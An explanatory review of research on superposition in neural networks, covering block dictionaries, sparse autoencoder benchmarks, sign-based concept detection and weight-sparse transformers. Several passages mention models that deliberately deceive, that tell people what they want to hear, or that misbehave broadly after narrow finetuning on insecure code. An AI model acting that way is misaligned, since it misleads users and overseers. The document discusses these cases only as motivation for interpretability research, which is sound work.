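Bigger blocks always reconstruct activations better, so reconstruction error can't show how many dimensions a feature needs. Fel and colleagues instead compared how many bits it would take to transmit an activation vector using each dictionary. The total has four parts:

1. The labels of the active blocks. Choosing *k* blocks out of *G* takes log₂ of the number of possible choices.
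2. The coordinates within those blocks.
3. Enough information about the remaining error to reach a set accuracy.
4. A share of the cost of transmitting the dictionary itself, spread over all the vectors it describes.

Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 blocks of three directions each, and ten blocks are active. Identifying the active blocks takes about 78 bits. If an SAE has the same 3,000 directions and 30 of them are active, identifying those takes about 239 bits. Both also need 30 coordinates, so the block dictionary saves about 161 bits by identifying directions three at a time.

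To choose how accurate the descriptions had to be, Fel and colleagues rounded the activations of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, more and more coarsely. Performance on classification and segmentation hardly fell until about 20% of the variance was lost, while for depth estimation the limit was about 10%. At both levels of accuracy, blocks described DINOv3's activations in fewer bits than single directions did. At the 20% level, this held for every dictionary size and number of active blocks tested, and the shortest descriptions used blocks with two to four dimensions. When Fel and colleagues allowed up to 16 dimensions per block, the blocks used about three on average.

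The saving from a block dictionary depends on how many latents an SAE would need to replace each block. If one latent were enough in the example, the SAE's labels would take only 94 bits, though its error would probably be larger. The comparison therefore suggests that DINOv3's activations vary together in small groups of dimensions often enough for blocks to be worthwhile. It doesn't show that DINOv3 uses each group as a unit, since a compact description may use parts that the network doesn't.

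### One curve feature instead of many

Fel and colleagues rotated an artificial curve through a full turn and measured how the contribution of one 16-dimensional block in InceptionV1 changed. The block was active for curves at every orientation, whereas each curve neuron and SAE latent covered only a narrow range of orientations.

In the block, a pattern that repeated once per turn accounted for 59% of the variance, one that repeated twice accounted for 18%, and one that repeated three times accounted for 12%. Each pattern spans a plane, so the three together need up to six dimensions. Some neurons in InceptionV1 respond equally to a curve and the same curve rotated by 180 degrees. According to Fel and colleagues, these neurons use the pattern that repeats twice.

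They conclude that the large number of curve latents is an artifact of the SAE and not a property of InceptionV1. This is plausible, but a 16-dimensional block has room for several related features, so finding one block that covers every orientation doesn't prove that the network has only one curve feature. A better test would change the angle within the block and check whether later neurons respond as if the curve had rotated.

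Fel and colleagues also found a block in DINOv3 whose strength followed the brightness of computer-generated scenes as the sun moved. They used blocks in the image generator SDXL to steer its output. These results give some evidence that the blocks are useful for more than compression.

None of this removes the need for superposition. Fel and colleagues expect blocks to overlap if too many dimensions are active at once, and they describe their model as "manifold superposition". For blocks, the second of the four tests has to add up the dimensions that each recoverable block requires, instead of counting the blocks. A layer with 768 dimensions would be in superposition if it held 300 independent features that each needed three dimensions, because they would need 900 in total. The results for these three image models, like the convex regions proposed for DINOv2, therefore limit the claim that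 each feature is one direction but do not refute the claim that features overlap.

### Forecasting with a small transformer

Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, found little use for an overcomplete dictionary in PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts quantities such as temperature or electricity use. The model divides past measurements into overlapping patches and treats each patch like a token.

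Yıldırım trained single-layer PatchTST models on eight common benchmarks. Their residual streams had 16 to 128 dimensions and their MLPs had 32 to 256 neurons. On weather and electricity data, the models were about as accurate as published three-layer versions. On road traffic data, their squared error was 5–8% higher.

For each model, Yıldırım trained SAEs on the activations of the MLP's neurons, with 0.5, 1 and 4 times as many latents as neurons. Replacing these activations with an SAE's reconstruction changed the forecast error by at most about 3%. The smallest and largest SAEs differed by only 0.214% on average. Yıldırım concludes that the larger SAEs found no additional features that mattered to the forecast.

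This conclusion requires the forecasts to depend on how activations vary between inputs, and in some models they hardly did. In one traffic model, the smallest SAE had an average of 0.3 active latents per patch, so at least 70% of patches had none. The SAE reconstructed all of those patches' activations as the same vector, yet the forecast error rose by only 3%. A larger dictionary can't improve the forecast much if the forecast hardly uses the information it adds. Yıldırım checked that the neurons matter by setting their activations to zero, but this also removes their average contribution. Replacing each activation with its average would show whether the variation matters.

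The larger dictionaries always reconstructed the activations more accurately. In a model of electrical transformer temperatures, for example, the reconstruction error fell from 0.0165 with the smallest SAE to 0.0085 with the largest. The larger dictionaries may have found more features, but feature splitting could also have reduced the error.

Yıldırım's other two tests don't settle the question. More than half of the latents were dead in only three of the 32 models, all trained on traffic data, and at most 7% were dead in the others, although the paper's summary describes large parts of the overcomplete dictionaries as inactive. Yıldırım also made the ten most active latents in each model five times as strong. This shifted the forecasts by an average of 0.031 on data scaled to a standard deviation of 1, but the most active latents may not be the most important.

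A simpler explanation for the results is that these forecasts require few features. Yıldırım also argues this, noting that a 16-dimensional residual stream is enough for several of the benchmarks. If so, finding no superposition would be consistent with the toy models. But Yıldırım examined only the MLP neurons, and superposition is more likely in the residual stream because it has half as many dimensions.

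The study therefore gives reason not to assume superposition in every model, but it does not rule out superposition even in these models. Yıldırım says that other forecasting models may use superposition, and cites two studies that found interpretable SAE latents in the Chronos models, which are trained on many kinds of time series.

### Single channels in a puzzle-playing network

An SAE may also be unnecessary if features already line up with single units. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found an example in a network that combines convolution with recurrence. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a later study of the same network, reports that it has three recurrent layers with 32 channels each and runs through them three times before every move.

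Taufeeque and colleagues trained SAEs on the 32 hidden-state values at each square of the board. They compared how well single channels, SAE latents and linear probes identified actions. On average, single channels had F1 scores 5.9% higher than SAE latents did. Linear probes that could combine all the channels did about as well as single channels.

Poor SAE training could explain why the latents did worse than single channels, but not why the probes did no better. Taufeeque and colleagues trained the probes on the correct answers, so the probes could have found a better direction if the action features had been spread over several channels. This is good evidence that those features line up with single channels. Polysemantic channels are therefore not a serious obstacle to reading the action features.

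The network may still have superposition elsewhere. In the toy models, the less important features overlap first. Actions are presumably among the most important features in a network that chooses moves, so testing them would miss any overlap among less important ones. The SAEs also covered only the hidden state, not the cell state, a second state that carries information forward in this type of network.

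The architecture may reduce the need for overlap as well, because one channel can represent "a box will move left from here" for every square. Sokoban also has few kinds of objects and only four directions of movement. To test for superposition, researchers would need to list many more properties of the board and check whether more than 32 of them can be read from the vector for one square.

### Reading concepts from signs

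Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, make the broadest claim that features can be read without a learned dictionary. Their method, called Bag of Dims, keeps only whether each entry of a transformer's residual stream is positive or negative:

1. Choose tokens that represent a concept, such as 50 names of animals.
2. For each entry, compare how often it is positive for those tokens and for the rest of the vocabulary. If it is positive for 90% of animals and 30% of other tokens, its score is (1 + 0.9 − 0.3)/2 = 0.8.
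3. Keep the entries that score at least 0.75 and record the sign that each usually has for the concept.
4. Score a new token by the share of these entries with the expected sign.

In four language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, this method separated 175 concepts from other tokens almost perfectly, with average AUCs above 0.99. In models with random weights, at most 11 of the 175 concepts were detectable, so the result depends on training.

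On Gemma 3-4B, the signs achieved an average AUC of 0.990, compared with 0.971 for the best single latent of a public SAE. An earlier version of Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims* had reported a much larger advantage, 0.952 to 0.824. The SAE was more accurate at classifying whole documents from one feature (89% compared with 84%), but the two methods were equally accurate when each could use 50 features.

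### Why signs work, and why features can still overlap

Keeping only the signs of a vector's entries preserves much of its direction. If the entries follow a bell curve around zero, the sign vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original. This helps explain why replacing every value in the final hidden state with its sign preserved 56–94% of the language models' top-five next-token accuracy.

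The signs of two vectors' entries also reflect the angle between the vectors. On average over all rotations of the axes, vectors 60 degrees apart have the same sign in two thirds of their entries, while perpendicular vectors agree in half. With thousands of entries, this difference is easy to detect. Signs could therefore identify concepts well even if no single entry had a special meaning. Repeating the analysis after applying the same random rotation to all the activation vectors would show whether the original axes matter.

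Counting matching signs is equivalent to projecting the signs onto a direction. For a concept defined by three positive entries and two negative ones, the score is, apart from a constant and a scale, the inner product of the signs with a vector that has 1 in the three positive positions, −1 in the two negative positions and 0 elsewhere. Nalagatla and colleagues found between 37,000 and 682,000 such concepts per model by grouping tokens with similar signs. If even a small fraction of these are separate features, they far outnumber the 2,560 dimensions of the smaller models, so many of their directions must overlap.

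However, most of the concepts are groups of about 20 tokens, and many can be found from the token embeddings alone. They may therefore reflect only the size of the vocabulary, like the single-token latents that Mamba and Pythia share.

Nalagatla and colleagues argue that the signs of a vector's entries provide room for features without relying on overlapping directions. D entries allow 3ᴰ − 1 sign patterns, since each entry can be expected to be positive, expected to be negative or left out. Fewer patterns can be present together, because if two active concepts require opposite signs in the same entry, at least one of them can't have its preferred sign there.

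Their evidence that entries act independently doesn't rule out overlap either. On average, knowing the sign of one entry revealed less than 0.006 bits about another. In Nalagatla's earlier paper, the figure was similarly low, at 0.005 bits, for a toy network with 200 input features and 20 dimensions. Sign patterns also recovered 23 of 24 features from a toy network with 20 dimensions.

The editing experiments suggest that concepts do share entries. Reversing a concept's signs during a forward pass made the language models less likely to produce its tokens, but only once the reversal covered about 200 to 500 entries. In the earlier paper, reversing the signs for one concept also affected others, and Nalagatla traced this to the entries they shared. This side effect resembles interference, and it disappeared when the edit left out the shared entries.

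The results outside language are less certain. In the earlier paper, at least one entry scored above 0.70 for nine of 12 image categories in DINOv2, 11 of 12 in a transformer trained on ImageNet labels and all 50 sound categories in an audio transformer. But some image categories had very few examples. There were only 11 flower images, so about nine of the 768 entries would score above 0.70 by chance if each sign were a coin flip, and nine did in DINOv2. The evidence is much stronger for primates, where 30 entries passed with 18 images and almost none would pass by chance.

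Signs also carry useful information in recurrent language models. Nalagatla and colleagues disrupted a word that a model needed to answer a question, then restored only the original signs in one early layer. In eight models, including Mamba-2.8B and RWKV-4-3B, this recovered a median of 94–100% of the lost probability of the correct answer, while using random signs instead made the answer even less likely.

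Nalagatla and colleagues say that their results don't refute superposition. The results do weaken the practical argument that researchers need to train a large dictionary to detect a concept, at least when they can name the concept and list examples. An SAE may still be useful for finding features that nobody has thought to look for, or for describing a document with only one or two latents.

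## Should interpretability research put superposition first?

The argument for working on superposition first is mainly about features that nobody has thought to name. It has four steps:

1. Superposition occurs in every architecture.
2. It keeps researchers from understanding a network one neuron at a time.
3. Claims about everything a model represents require a complete list of its features, which superposition makes hard to produce.
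4. Because superposition is so general, a solution would carry over as architectures change.

Elhage and colleagues argue for the second and third steps. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) treats superposition as an obstacle researchers must overcome before they can do much else, and hopes that work on one model will transfer to others. He calls nearly everything in the essay extremely speculative.

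The essay also explains why researchers should start from features rather than from the behavior they care about. Suppose one layer of an image classifier detects snouts, fur and eyes, and the next combines them into a dog-head detector. A linear probe can find dog heads in the earlier layer, because snouts, fur and eyes together predict them well, even though the network hasn't computed that feature yet. Probes can therefore mislead researchers about how a network works, though this doesn't matter if they only want to know whether the photograph shows a dog.

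In a preliminary note in 2025, Olah and others extended the concern from activations to weights. According to Shi and colleagues, Olah and his coauthors argue from toy models that a weight between two features in superposition mixes a real connection with the effects of overlapping directions. Olah and his coauthors conjecture, with low confidence, that this makes it hard to find circuits that hold for every input.

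### What superposition adds to polysemantic neurons

The second step is right about units like 4e:55, but the problem isn't specific to superposition, since perpendicular features that are rotated relative to the neurons also cause it. Superposition does make features harder to find. Without it, Elhage and colleagues point out, researchers could find one feature's direction, remove it from every activation vector and look for the next feature in what remains.

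Removing one feature's direction changes the other features unless they are perpendicular to it. For example, three features might have the directions (1, 0), (−½, 0.87) and (−½, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Removing the first direction leaves the other two on a single line, at 0.87 and −0.87. Only the difference between their values remains, and it is zero when both are equally active.

### Whether safety claims need a complete list

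Elhage and colleagues want a complete list of features so that they can rule out deliberate deception. They expect even a safe model to have features for deception, because a model that represents the world has to represent its unpleasant parts. Researchers would therefore have to check what each deception feature does, and a list containing 99% of a model's features could leave out one used for deliberate deception.

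"Toy Models of Superposition" also discusses studying a model on one narrow set of inputs at a time. In its toy models, features that occur together tend to have perpendicular directions, so there may be little superposition to undo within such a set. But a safety claim has to hold for all inputs, including unusual ones.

Even a complete list of features wouldn't be enough, because researchers would still have to trace the circuits. Olah says the plan requires solving scalability as well as superposition and has a significant chance of failing. Existing dictionaries are also far from complete. Shi and colleagues report that the researchers who trained up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet expected to be orders of magnitude short of its full set of features.

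Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs to be complete to be useful. Marks, who has used SAEs to find and edit circuits, argued in an online discussion that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate versions should already help. Marks attributed only about 35% of the field's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems, and most of the rest to overseeing a model's reasoning when no data can isolate the part that matters. For example, a model that says what it believes and one that says what people want to hear might give the same answers on all the available data. Another participant doubted that this would be common if developers worked hard enough to collect better data.

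In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want guarantees that don't depend on dividing a model into basic features. They borrow from renormalization, a framework physicists use to describe large systems without tracking every detail. They aim to keep a manageable set of coarse features and show that changes to everything else can alter a chosen behavior by at most ε. If a model's score for refusing a request is 3 points above the threshold and ε is 1, no change to what was discarded can make it comply.

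A bound like this could replace the complete list, but Greenspan and colleagues expect rigorous versions only in toy models and restricted settings at first. Rare features could make the bound hard to prove for a large model. A feature active on one token in a million adds almost nothing to a layer's average variation, so a method that ranks features by variation would discard it, even if it controlled the behavior in question. Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk that details which look negligible will turn out to affect large-scale behavior.

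### Which architectures the argument needs

The first step is stronger than the evidence supports. In the Sokoban network, for instance, the features for actions line up with single channels. But the conclusion requires superposition only in the models whose behavior matters most. Olah quotes a similar point from the Circuits project, that circuits research could continue even if features and circuits weren't universal.

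Important models may include hybrids such as Qwen3.5, which mix attention with recurrent layers. Both kinds of layer read from and write to the residual stream, so a method for listing the stream's features should work on a hybrid without much change. But the method would miss information in the recurrent state until a layer wrote it to the stream. WriteSAE's dictionaries for that state worked much less well in the larger Qwen3.5 model than in the smaller one. Shi and colleagues found no large-scale study of superposition in a selective state-space language model.

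The fourth step depends more on universality, but even if superposition occurred everywhere, the same method might not resolve it everywhere. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs that Kendiukhov trained on two models of gene activity in single cells. Between 29% and 59% of the latents matched entries in biological databases. But when experimenters suppressed 48 transcription factors (proteins that control other genes), only three produced a specific response in the latents. The training procedure worked in a new field, but the latents were much less useful for predicting what genes do.

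### DeepMind's decision

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it was giving fundamental SAE research lower priority for the time being. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts when the prompts differed from the training data. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which require little compute.

The decision rested on more than this experiment. In the discussion with Marks, a member of the team said that several other practical tests had failed, that SAEs had many flaws (including absorption and missing features), and that most of their few successes seemed contrived or niche.

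Marks replied that the harmful-intent experiment didn't test how well SAEs decompose a model, because even with a perfect decomposition, a probe limited to a few latents might generalize no better than one that uses the whole activation vector. Another commenter argued that a model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the benchmark's. A latent could then match the model's concept exactly and still score worse than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels. This commenter suggested testing whether latents predict the model's behavior, such as whether it refuses a request.

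That would be a fairer test of what SAEs reveal about a model, but a linear probe would still be the better choice for detecting harmful prompts.

### Benchmarks on practical tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs in conditions that should favor them, such as scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled training data. According to Shi and colleagues, probes that used SAE latents won on some datasets but on average did worse than logistic regression, an ordinary linear classifier, in every condition. SAEs also looked promising for finding misleading correlations and low-quality datasets until simple baselines achieved similar results. In a post titled *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say that simple baselines repeatedly matched promising SAE results, even though they had wanted SAEs to win.

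Wu and colleagues compared ways of steering two Gemma-2 models toward 500 concepts, as Shi and colleagues describe. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for expressing the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that expresses the concept perfectly but ignores the instruction scores 0.

| Method | How it steers the model | Mean score |
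|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| Rank-one finetuning | Learns a small change to the activations | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | Adds the average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.239 |
| SAE latent | Adds the direction of a latent whose label matches the concept | 0.165 |

Difference-in-means won 58.7% of the direct comparisons with SAE latents, a smaller advantage than one might expect from the average scores. Both did far worse than prompting, so the benchmark is as much evidence of the difficulty of steering with a single direction as it is evidence about SAEs.

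Part of the problem was choosing the right latent. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with supervised labeling and selection. SAE steering then came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a common finetuning method, though prompting was still better.

An experiment Anthropic reported in May 2026 helps explain why selection matters so much. In each test, a language model had to choose among three to five similar latents and pick the one that would steer a prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random, Shi and colleagues report that the model averaged 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each latent, and 0.355 when it also saw information about the latent's effects on outputs and later latents. A description of what activates a latent is therefore a poor guide to what the latent does. The experiment used only ten groups of latents, which came from transcoders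 rather than SAEs.

SAEs did better at a task that required removing a misleading cue. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions on data in which gender perfectly matched profession. A person then examined the 67 latents that mattered most in the small model Pythia-70M and removed 55 that seemed unrelated to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 24% to 76%, while removing 55 random latents had no effect. In Gemma-2-2B, the same method raised it from 18% to 50%.

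The method didn't require labeled examples of gender, but the person using it had to know that gender was the problem. Marks later acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words also works well, which suggests the task was easier than it had seemed.

### SAEs and superposition are separate questions

These benchmarks evaluate SAEs, not superposition. An SAE can go wrong even without superposition, as the earlier diagonal latent example showed, and a layer could hold thousands of overlapping features that no SAE recovers. Poor SAE results therefore leave the original problem unsolved.

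The most popular method has produced few clear practical gains despite a lot of work. This can still count against giving superposition priority, because priorities depend on the chance of success as well as on importance. Greenspan and colleagues view the same history more favorably. They note that the field went from toy models to a widely used tool in under a year, and they want to repeat this process with a theory that doesn't assume features are directions.

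Research on superposition can also be useful without a complete list of features. Shi and colleagues describe work by Minegishi and colleagues on why finetuning a model on narrow data, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. Minegishi and colleagues argue that strengthening one feature also strengthens others with overlapping directions, including harmful ones.

In Gemma-2 2B, removing the half of the training examples closest to toxic features reduced misaligned answers from 87 to 57, more than removing a random half did. Having a language model choose which examples to remove worked about as well, so knowing the geometry had little practical benefit. The result still supports the explanation.

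### Training sparse models instead

Elhage and colleagues suggested training models without superposition as one solution. An L1 penalty on the hidden activations achieves this in their toy models. They expected that removing superposition from real language models would greatly reduce performance, because these models seem to have many very rare features. Some people, for example, are probably mentioned less than once in a million tokens.

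They expected that slightly reducing superposition would hardly raise the loss. Training should settle at the amount of superposition with the lowest loss, and near that minimum the loss rises roughly with the square of the change in superposition. If reducing superposition by 10% raised the loss by 0.01, reducing it by 1% would raise the loss by about 0.0001.

OpenAI researchers tried a related approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), training transformers with most weights forced to zero. On a set of simple tasks, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar pretraining loss. Removing only a task's circuit severely reduced performance on that task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers can explain many of the nonzero weights one at a time,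 which they can't do in dense models.

These results are promising for interpretability, but smaller circuits don't show that a model has less superposition. The residual stream also became sparser as the weights did, which could mean that features line up better with single entries. But an entry can be zero on most inputs and still represent two features, as in the toy example h = f₁ − f₂. The comparison also matches models by loss, not by the computation needed to reach it, so it doesn't show whether sparse models can be competitive.

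Sparse training is thus an alternative to SAEs as a way of solving superposition. Its most direct limitation is that it produces a new model, whereas people also want to understand the dense models already in use. The OpenAI researchers address this with "bridges", linear maps that convert between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. They train the sparse model and the bridges together so that a mixture of sparse and dense layers still predicts text well.

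### What became of the questions from 2022

Shi and colleagues assessed 50 open questions from Elhage and colleagues' 2022 work and a broader 2025 research agenda. They consider two answered positively, 31 partly answered, and eight still open. They report negative findings for six and think three need reformulating. The table shows the ten questions from 2022 that they discuss individually.

| Question | Verdict | Reason |
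|---|---|---|
| Is there a toy model that can be solved exactly? | Yes | Scherlis and colleagues solved a quadratic version |
| Can dictionary learning run on a frontier model? | Yes | Researchers have trained 16 million latents on GPT-4 |
| How many features can a layer hold? | Partly answered | The number depends on the decoder |
| What can a network compute with features in superposition? | Partly answered | There are limits for some kinds of function, but researchers built the working examples by hand |
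| Does dictionary learning find the model's own directions? | Not reliably | Recovery varies greatly with the data and the test |
| How many latents should a dictionary have? | No single number | Latents from one dictionary can be split into latents from another |
| What pushes a dictionary toward the model's features? | Standard objectives aren't enough | An SAE can minimize its loss without finding them |
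| Can activations alone prove superposition? | Needs reformulating | The answer depends on a list of features, an error tolerance and a type of decoder |
| Does superposition disappear in wider models? | Open | There is no general condition for when it would |
| Can it be eliminated, not just reduced? | Open | No surveyed method reduces it without losing capability |

The two positive answers show that the research is feasible. The negative findings mostly concern whether SAEs recover the right features. A model with a known list of features would help answer several of the other questions, and Elhage and colleagues suggested that even an uncompetitive model without superposition could help in this way.

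The 2025 agenda also includes the question of whether superposition accurately describes trained models or is only a useful way to describe them. Shi and colleagues consider this open too, because none of the studies they surveyed counts how many features from a stated list can be read back from a layer of a trained network. The first step in the argument for prioritizing superposition therefore lacks its most direct test, even for language transformers.

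Weight-sparse models might make that test possible. If researchers could identify a sparse model's features, they could use the bridges to look for the same features in a dense one. They could then count how many can be read back from a single layer and compare that count with the layer's number of dimensions.
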